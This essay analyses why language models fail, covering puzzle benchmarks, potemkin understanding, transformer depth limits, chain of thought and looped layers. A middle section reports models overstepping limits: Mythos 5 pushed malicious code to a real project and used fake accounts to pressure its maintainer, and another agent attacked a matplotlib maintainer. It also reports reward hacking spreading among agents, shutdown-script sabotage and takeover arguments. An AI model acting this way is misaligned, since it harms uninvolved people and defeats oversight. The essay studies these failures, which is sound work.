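Newer models still fail as problems get harder, though at higher levels of difficulty than earlier models did. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for six models on nine puzzles, each at several levels of difficulty. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but at level 4 all except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed completely. On River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro were reliable at every level, while the others often failed from level 2 onwards. The checkers puzzle was harder. Several models failed at level 2, and the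 models generally failed at the top levels, although GPT-5 Pro lasted longest. Developers have released stronger models since, so these results probably understate what the best models can do now.

Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with a real algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden drop points to shortcuts. This doesn't follow, because their own formula for the chance of success implies that accumulating errors also produce a sudden drop. They also count incomplete or unreadable answers as collapses, which mixes reasoning errors with problems of length and format.

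The uneven results are better evidence of missing ability. GPT-5 Pro was far ahead on logic problems, yet failed at level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level, but it often failed River Crossing. If these models had one general ability to follow rules and keep track of a changing position, it should have carried over better from one puzzle to another.

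### Explaining a rule and failing to apply it

The models Lawsen tested could write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, while models of the same period could not reliably carry out the moves. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of mismatch. Its title refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

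Their starting point is that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Let *f\** be the correct judgement of which examples fit a concept, and *F* the set of all the ways in which people might interpret it. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" set if, for every *f* in *F*,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

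A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must then understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them correctly but still gets other cases wrong. This can happen only if the model misunderstands the concept in a way that no person would, so an exam designed for people is weak evidence of what the model understands.

In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then chooses a word that doesn't rhyme when asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem. When asked about its answer, it recognises that the words don't rhyme.

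Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The potemkin rate is the share of later questions a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. For yes-or-no questions, this share is doubled so that random guessing gives a rate of 1. The average rate was 0.40 for producing an example, 0.40 for editing one and 0.55 for deciding whether an example fits the concept. Because that last task uses yes-or-no questions, a rate of 0.55 means that a little over a quarter of the answers were wrong.

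The rhyme example could be a slip. GPT-4o knew the scheme and could tell that the words didn't rhyme, so it may have failed only because it chose a word before checking it. But a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can apply a concept, because definitions are common in training data and reciting one is a different task. Errors in deciding whether an example fits are harder to explain as slips, since the model doesn't have to compose anything. We can't tell from the rates alone which explanation is right, because Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models explain a concept correctly but fail to use it, and did not measure whether the failures go away when the model has room to check its work.

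### What would separate the two views

If the slip explanation is right, a model will succeed on new instances once an experimenter lifts the right constraint, without extra instruction in the skill. For the rhyme scheme, the experimenter could give the model new poems and let it draft, check and revise a line, without hinting at which word is wrong. If the model then filled the blanks correctly, the original failure was a slip. If it could repeat the definition but still approved words that don't rhyme, the better explanation would be that it couldn't apply the concept.

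Webb and colleagues left out a comparison that the shuffled-alphabet test needs. Researchers should give the model problems in freshly shuffled alphabets, with and without room to write out its steps, and with and without code. If writing out its steps is enough for the model to succeed, it had an ability that didn't show under the original prompts. If it succeeds only when code turns the letters into numbers, it probably can't handle an unfamiliar order by itself.

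When a prompt improves a model's performance, the hardest explanation to rule out is that the prompt added instruction. Raju and Netrapalli greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's multiplication by telling it to rewrite each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place. Flash did better with this prompt than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. The labels may have helped attention find the right digits, as Raju and Netrapalli intended, but the prompt also taught the model a method. A fairer test would label the digits without suggesting a method.

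The ignorance view should also be open to testing. It predicts that failures will depend more on how unfamiliar a task is than on how long it is, and that they will persist when the model has room to work and a reliable record of where it is. For the Tower of Hanoi, a program could display the position after every move and ask for only the next one, with the disks labelled in random order. Getting through all 255 moves for eight disks would be strong evidence that the model has the procedure, while doing well with the usual labels and badly with random ones would be strong evidence that it doesn't.

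## The view that the failures come from what training rewarded

Some failures raise a model's score, whereas moving the wrong disk in the Tower of Hanoi does not. For example, a coding agent that can't fix a program can edit the tests so that the broken program passes, and a grader that checks only the test results will give it full marks. Some researchers think the failures that matter most in capable models are of this kind, in which the model competently pursues a wrong goal.

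Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, briefly made this argument at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

Cotra (2022) set out the reasoning in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model on many kinds of work by having people rate the results. The raters make mistakes, some of them predictable. A model that works out what they will approve of, and delivers that, gets higher ratings than one that is always honest. Penalising the tricks that raters catch may not help much, since it can also teach the model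 to use tricks they won't catch.

A simple calculation shows how strong the pressure can be. Developers often reward a high score while penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If training strikes this balance perfectly, the probability of an output *y* becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the probability before training, *R* is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a model cheats on 1% of its tries, that cheating scores 1 and an honest attempt 0.5, and that β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of cheating by e⁵, or about 148, and the model ends up cheating 60% of the time.

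Greater ability can make a model more or less likely to learn to cheat. Training can only reinforce cheats that the model tries, and a more able model can find more of them. But it also scores higher when it works honestly, which reduces the advantage of cheating. If honest attempts score 0.9, the same training leaves cheating at under 3%. The pressure to cheat should therefore be greatest on tasks that the model can't yet do well, and it will last as long as developers keep adding harder tasks.

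On this view, a serious failure is also more likely to reflect a wrong goal when the model is more capable. Suppose that 70 of a model's serious failures come from ignorance, 20 are slips and 10 come from a wrong goal. If its successor has 7 failures from ignorance, 10 slips and 10 failures from a wrong goal, the share from a wrong goal has risen from 10% to 37%, although their number is the same. The explanation that the model could not do better then covers a smaller share of the failures. People who hold this view can accept that some failures are slips, such as when an agent deletes someone's emails because compaction removed the instruction to ask first. But the argument assumes that wrong goals don't become rarer as fast as the other causes, and Hägele and colleagues, in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), expect failures on long, hard tasks to be mostly inconsistent.

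### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI agents could break into computer systems. The agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the company's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet.

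Most of the 122 runs went as intended. In ten runs, UK AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm.

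This could have been an honest mistake. Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Compaction may have made the mistake worse, because the summary also used that word.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations by replaying the episode. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, replaced the misleading words, and added up to 16 clarifications. Some gave evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise, and others stated outright that the attack would affect real people and was out of scope. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the results of its commands. They also gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about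 the maintainer and the scope of the test.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the original record, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

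### Why simple ignorance doesn't fit

The replays test whether removing a constraint also removes the failure. If Mythos 5 attacked because it lacked the relevant facts, or because compaction had garbled them, correcting the summary should have stopped it. Its answers to direct questions show that it could also draw the right conclusion from those facts.

The pattern of Mythos 5's errors is further evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. In some answers it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its environment was artificial. Less capable Anthropic models used fewer of these arguments,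 so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. Every invalid argument also favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Confusion or sampling noise should sometimes have produced bad arguments for the opposite conclusion.

Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on. Another model judged the new evidence in 25 of these runs. It found that the evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and towards a link in only one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards whatever lets the model finish its task.

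The wrong goal in this case would be the narrow one of finishing the exercise regardless of who gets hurt. Anthropic's September 2026 review of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. When investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

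That last result could also have occurred because a long history distracted the model from the evidence. The UK AISI replays make this less likely, because they replaced the history with a summary that repeated the relevant facts many times. But they don't rule out every kind of slip. The edited summary still listed continuing the attack among the next steps, so Mythos 5 was working from a document that contradicted itself. A direct question about harm also draws the model's attention to something it may not consider during a task. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Failing to consider known information at the right moment is close to a slip, although it wouldn't explain why the model's bad arguments all led to the same conclusion.

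### Whether more capable models attack more

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them to find out how common the behaviour was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main kind of reason in its chain of thought when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
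|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Part of this fits the argument from growing ability. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it predicted that the attack would be impractical, and the rate of delivered attacks rose with each of the two later OpenAI models. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with more context. If so, relaxing a performance limit would have made its behaviour worse.

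The newest Anthropic models go against the trend by attacking far less than Mythos 5, so greater ability doesn't make such attacks inevitable. But they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend), which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The experiment therefore can't show whether the newer models have better goals or are better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

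All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, where the assignment is to break into systems. Anthropic describes a case outside testing in a summary of its research on such behaviour. After a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a change of mind.

### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) studied a milder failure on a much larger scale. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those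 with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Sampling noise can't explain why the agents cheated more often when a neighboring agent had cheated. If cheating came only from an unlucky draw of tokens, it would be about as common either way. The agents also kept cheating when they moved on to new tasks. An unlucky draw on one task has no effect on the next, and copying a single trick wouldn't explain cheating on tasks where that trick didn't apply. The agents had apparently learned something more general, such as a readiness to look for shortcuts.

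The cheating doesn't have to come from a goal the agents had all along. An agent that sees a cheat accepted may reasonably conclude that the rules are looser than it thought. The weak effect of rejection counts against this explanation, since a rejected cheat should suggest the opposite. The agents may also have been continuing a pattern in their context, as language models do. Vaid's results show that cheating in finished models is systematic and depends on what the models see, but they don't show that training on scores made the models ready to cheat.

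### When an apparent goal is confusion

Researchers have mistaken confusion for a goal before. In July 2025, a UK AISI report criticised tests of whether AI systems scheme, or secretly work against their users. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the report found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. It compared them to the ape-language research of the 1970s, the period of Nim Chimpsky, when excited researchers read too much into a few striking signs.

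The best example of such a correction concerns shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and kept working, which looked like self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setting and found that it treated the maths problems as its main task and the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing them. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, whereas a model trying to preserve itself should have continued to resist.

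Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) later found, in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, that several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when the instructions told them not to interfere. The rate depended heavily on the wording and reached 97% in some versions. Ambiguous instructions therefore explained much of the sabotage, but not all of it.

One of the incidents in Anthropic's September review looks like the same kind of confusion. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of an exercise. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was permitted. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

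The added facts had little effect on Mythos 5, unlike Opus 4.7, but its results differ less from those of the shutdown experiments than they seem to. In those experiments, Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models which instruction took priority. The nearest equivalent in the UK AISI replays is the explicit order not to attack, which stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs. Perhaps Mythos 5, too, was mainly unsure which consideration took priority. That would not explain why it put finishing the task first when it had no such order, since most people don't need to be told not to attack a stranger's project for the sake of an exercise.

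### Whether training rewarded it

One would expect training that rewards finished tasks to produce a habit of putting the task first. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning arrives at convenient conclusions. They call their evidence for this indirect because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

Anthropic searched its reinforcement learning records for the cause of biased reasoning, and the results count against the simplest version of this view, that training directly rewarded the behaviour. The records contained biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on, as it should have if the exercises had rewarded it directly. Anthropic found no single root cause. Adding more alignment exercises to the training did reduce biased reasoning, so what training rewards can weaken the behaviour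 even if it didn't create it.

Training may still have rewarded persistence in general, with the biased arguments appearing only when the model needs an excuse to persist. To test this, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same difficult tasks, accepting any finished result from the first copy but deducting marks from the second for overstepping limits. If the first copy attacked more often in replays like UK AISI's, and the difference grew during training, the reward would be the likely cause.

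## Limited computation per token

A transformer runs every input through the same number of layers. Within each layer, it processes all positions in parallel, so a longer prompt adds computation but not sequential steps. Any step that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer.

A problem that seems to need many steps may still fit within a transformer's fixed number of layers. Adding up 1,000 numbers one after another takes 999 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on takes only ten rounds if the additions in each round happen at the same time. The fixed depth matters for problems that have no such shortcut or whose shortcut the model hasn't learned.

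### What fits into a fixed number of layers

Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn some zeros and ones into a single zero or one. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a constant depth, regardless of input length, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Each gate may compute NOT, or it may compute AND, OR, or a majority vote over any number of inputs.

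Standard transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that theorists prove this by building a small circuit for each operation in a layer and joining the circuits together. The combined circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed, and it needs majority gates because attention averages over many positions. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have at most about log *n* bits. It covers every setting of the weights, so further training can't get a model past the bound.

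TC⁰ includes multiplying and dividing long numbers and adding up long lists of them, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out. Yuan and colleagues mistakenly count multi-digit addition among the problems that a fixed number of layers rules out. If a model gets a long sum wrong without showing its working, the theorem doesn't explain the error.

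For harder problems, the claim that they lie outside TC⁰ always rests on an unproven assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, name the assumption behind each claim:

| Problem that a transformer can't solve at once for every input length | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Following any machine with a finite number of states | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, the class of circuits with two-input gates whose depth may grow with log *n* |
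| Deciding whether a map of one-way streets has a route between two places | TC⁰ ≠ NL, the problems that a machine able to guess can solve with very little memory |
| Deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules is free of contradictions | TC⁰ ≠ P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Researchers generally believe all three assumptions, but when Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey in August 2026, nobody had even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P. Li and colleagues show that if each value in the network has a fixed number of bits, the network can compute only functions in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably can't determine whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones, so this limit doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

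### What a chain of thought adds

When a model writes a token, that token enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so the model can build on a result it has already computed. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth to zero. How much this helps depends on how fast the chain of thought grows with the length of the input.

A chain of about log *n* tokens, which is ten for an input of 1,000, adds very little. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with such a chain can solve only problems that need very little memory (the class L), so it still can't solve the street-map problem unless L equals NL. Li and colleagues prove a tighter bound for one way of storing numbers, under which the transformer can still solve only problems in TC⁰. If each of the ten tokens can be a 0 or a 1, only 1,024 chains are possible, and a TC⁰ circuit can try all of them in parallel and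 keep the one that the model would have written.

A chain that grows in proportion to *n* adds much more. The model can then simulate any finite-state machine by writing down the state after each symbol, whereas a single pass can't simulate all of them if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. With about *n*² tokens it can solve the street-map problem, and with polynomially many it can solve exactly the problems in P. These positive results assume a slightly idealised form of attention and show only that suitable weights exist, which training may not find.

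### Five people and six swaps

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve each hold an object, one of which is an apple, and pairs of them swap objects. Who has the apple at the end?

| Swap | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | apple | book | coin | disc | egg |
| Ann and Ben | book | apple | coin | disc | egg |
| Ben and Dee | book | disc | coin | apple | egg |
| Ann and Cal | coin | disc | book | apple | egg |
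| Dee and Eve | coin | disc | book | egg | apple |
| Cal and Dee | coin | disc | egg | book | apple |
| Ann and Eve | apple | disc | egg | book | coin |

A model that has to answer at once gets the first row and the list of swaps, and its next token must be "Ann". It can't find the answer by searching the list for the apple, because the swaps name only people, and what each swap moved depends on all the swaps before it. A model that writes out each row needs only the previous row and the next swap, so the thousandth swap is no harder to work out than the first.

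Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this problem that used sequences of rearrangements of five items. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was usually about 20%, the same as guessing among five items. When the models wrote out the partial results, they solved the problem. To test whether the written steps helped only by teaching the models more during training, Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the same partial results without being able to write them down and reread them. Those models did not solve the problem well, so the improvement came from the extra computation rather than the more detailed teaching.

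The theorem applies only to five or more objects. With three or four, a circuit of fixed depth can handle any number of swaps, because the rearrangements break down into simpler operations that the circuit can carry out. Rearrangements of five objects don't break down this way. As *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) explains, Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking them is as hard as any problem in NC¹. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking tasks into four nested classes on similar grounds, and the five-object problem belongs only to the widest. Some tracking errors are therefore avoidable. For example, a sample prompt in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) has three people exchanging an apple and a banana, and no theorem rules out a transformer getting that right at once.

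### At what length a real model fails

The theorems imply that a given model will fail at some number of swaps, but they don't specify the number. It could be very large, because swaps can be combined in pairs much as sums can. A network can merge the first two swaps into one rearrangement, the next two into another, and so on, halving the number in each round. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that language models trained on this problem learn a procedure much like this one. Some of them first narrow down the answer by computing whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

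A thousand swaps need about ten rounds of merging. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer can carry out such a procedure for any finite-state machine, and calculates how many layers it needs. With 32 layers, it can handle inputs of up to 107 symbols, and with 80 layers, up to 440,000. The maximum length doubles with about every four layers added. In theory, a large model has enough depth for almost any list of swaps that a person would type.

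This weakens the simplest version of the argument, that a model miscounts or loses track because it has too few layers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, the depth that transformers needed closely matched the theory, but those transformers were trained only on the task being tested. A general-purpose model learns mostly from ordinary text, where long lists of swaps are rare, so it may never have learned to merge them. If it fails at 50 swaps, the cause is partly its depth and partly what it has learned to do with that depth. It may still be able to track objects one swap at a time if it writes out the rows.

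### How much models can do without writing

Current models whose reasoning can be switched off behave roughly as the theory suggests. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on three kinds of yes-or-no problem, including whether a path connects two points in a network, with 500 instances of each size. Without reasoning, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning at any level, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Depth can't be the whole explanation, though, because another of the problems was to find the majority in a list, which a single majority gate can do.

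*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) looked for the same pattern across ordinary benchmarks, using models with no built-in reasoning phase. On most benchmarks, a strict cap on output kept the models from writing out their steps. Lifting the cap helped more on tasks that seemed to require more successive steps (a rank correlation of 0.66 over 15 data points), and the gain did not track the length of the output. On two multiple-choice benchmarks that the researchers classed as shallow, meaning that they require few successive steps, models scored 68–95% with only 32 tokens. But the researchers assigned these depths themselves, and the theorems' exact definition of depth does not apply to a general-knowledge quiz.

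The broadest measurement comes from Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. With a large group of co-authors, they ran 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding, general knowledge and the use of tools. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

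$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln t)}}$$

where *t* is the time a person typically needs for a question, *P* is the model's chance of getting it right, and *a* and *b* are constants that they estimated from the results. The curve crosses 50% at *t* = *e*^(*a*/*b*), which is the model's time horizon. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days.

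The human times are the weakest part of this. They are meant to be the average time a person would take with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and Ward and colleagues ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and asked it to estimate the missing ones. They allowed for random error, but the model's estimates could also be consistently too long or too short. If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, GPT-5.5's horizon would also be too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the estimates for hard questions were too long, the doubling time would be wrong too. The trend stayed roughly the same when they used only questions with measured times, so the doubling time is probably more reliable than the three-minute horizon.

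The time a person needs to answer a question is also a poor measure of how many successive steps it requires. A person may spend three minutes trying to remember something that a model recalls at once, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall. They therefore also measured each question by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini used to solve it in eight tries. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens without writing out any reasoning, and the horizon doubled every 437 days. Much of a chain of thought must therefore be work that a stronger model can skip or do in parallel.

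Models that are allowed to write out their reasoning have improved faster. Ward and colleagues compare their trend for immediate answers with an earlier estimate that the horizon for software tasks doubled every 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and the researchers attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning. Models are getting better at immediate answers, but the gap between those answers and their best work is widening.

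### Adding computation without adding words

Meaningless filler gives a model extra computation without any words that could remind it of a fact or a method. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed rows of dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and the point where the model had to answer. One task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements. Another was to answer two-hop questions, which require the model to find one fact and use it to find another. For example, one question asked for the last letter of the name of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

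| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a given number to a recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
| Adding two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of a name the model has to recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solving a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

This is one of the cleanest available tests of what happens when a constraint is removed. The dots give the model no facts or method, and filler placed before the question didn't help, so a longer prompt was not enough by itself. DeepSeek V3 could solve about twice as many of the equations as its immediate answers suggested.

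The dots give the network more positions at which to work in parallel, but they don't add depth. Each dot passes through the same layers as any other token and carries no finished result back to the first layer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that even a polynomial amount of filler leaves a transformer within TC⁰. Some failures of immediate answers therefore come from too little parallel computation in each layer rather than too few layers.

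Brauer and colleagues also converted the vectors at the filler dots into the tokens they most resembled. In the task with two elements, the first atomic number appeared early in the filler, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared just before the answer. When the model was wrong, both atomic numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing. A readable value might not affect the answer, so they also copied the contents of the filler positions from one question to another. In the simplest task, this moved the other question's answer from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the model produced that answer 13% of the time.

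Filler doesn't always help, and it can interfere with a calculation. It made little difference to Qwen 3 480B, a model of comparable size. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that it didn't help another Qwen model on an arithmetic task where accuracy was near zero. On four-digit multiplication, a row of Fibonacci numbers raised that model's accuracy by 1.5%, but rows of animal or fruit names lowered it from about 90% to almost zero.

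### Facts that arrive too late

Depth can matter even for very short chains of reasoning, such as two-hop questions. A model may know who sang "Superstition" and who that singer's mother is, yet fail when asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that the network often identifies the linking fact, here the singer, but that its higher layers then don't use it.

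One explanation is that the singer's name emerges too late, after the network has passed the layers that could have used it. Biran and colleagues, whose work Brauer and colleagues describe, found that models identify the linking fact in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. They copied the vector from a later layer back into an earlier one so that the network could process it again. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, though the typical effect may be smaller. The corrected answers are good examples of slips because the experimenters gave the network nothing that it hadn't computed itself.

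Questions that need a longer chain of lookups are harder. On three-hop questions, Greenblatt found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was right 18% of the time when it answered at once and 34% of the time with 300 counting tokens as filler. These questions are hard because each lookup uses particular layers, and the network passes through them only once per token. A model that writes down the singer's name can start the second lookup from the first layer. Complexity theorems don't explain the difficulty, since two or three lookups take a fixed number of steps, which is well within TC⁰.

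### Running the same layers again

A network can also gain depth by repeating some of its layers. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats layers in this way. (It is the model that needed several rounds to work out that the glow sticks were too big for the jars.) Huginn has eight layers and can run the middle four as many times as the user chooses. With 32 repetitions, the input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers before the model produces a token.

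Huginn was tested on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and wrote out its reasoning. It solved none of the problems with one repetition. With 32 repetitions and the same weights, it solved 35%, or 42% under more lenient marking. The zero exaggerates the benefit of repetition, because Huginn was trained with about 32 repetitions on average and rarely with only one. A fairer comparison is with a similar model that had no repeated layers. After the same amount of training, early in Huginn's development, Huginn solved 9% of the problems and the other model solved 2%.

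Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, found that extra depth did not make up for a lack of written reasoning. They tested Huginn, a model that can run some of its layers repeatedly, on GSM8K math problems. When Huginn had to answer without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with four repetitions to 4.9% with 32, and going up to 256 brought no further improvement. With written reasoning, it scored at least 25%. They also looked inside the network for signs that it worked out an intermediate result before the final answer, and found little evidence of this.

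In theory, repeated layers should do better than that. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove that repetition can be more efficient than a written chain of thought on problems with many parts that a network can work on in parallel, because a chain of thought has to handle them one by one. But a network has to learn to use its repetitions. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of looped models typically peaks at a certain number of repetitions and then drops sharply. Huginn is also small by current standards, so its results don't show how much a large model could gain.

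### Models that are free to reason

Limited computation per token can explain why a model fails when it has to answer at once, which may happen more often than users realise. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, partly based on how complex a request seems. If the router underestimates how complex a question is, the fast model may fail where the reasoning model would have succeeded.

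Fixed depth is a much weaker explanation when a model can reason at length, because the model can break a calculation into steps that each fit into one pass. One of the main cases where the limit still matters is when the model stops reasoning too soon, as the models in *The Illusion of Thinking* seem to have done when they left most of their token allowance unused on the largest puzzles. A larger allowance would not help a model that stops early.

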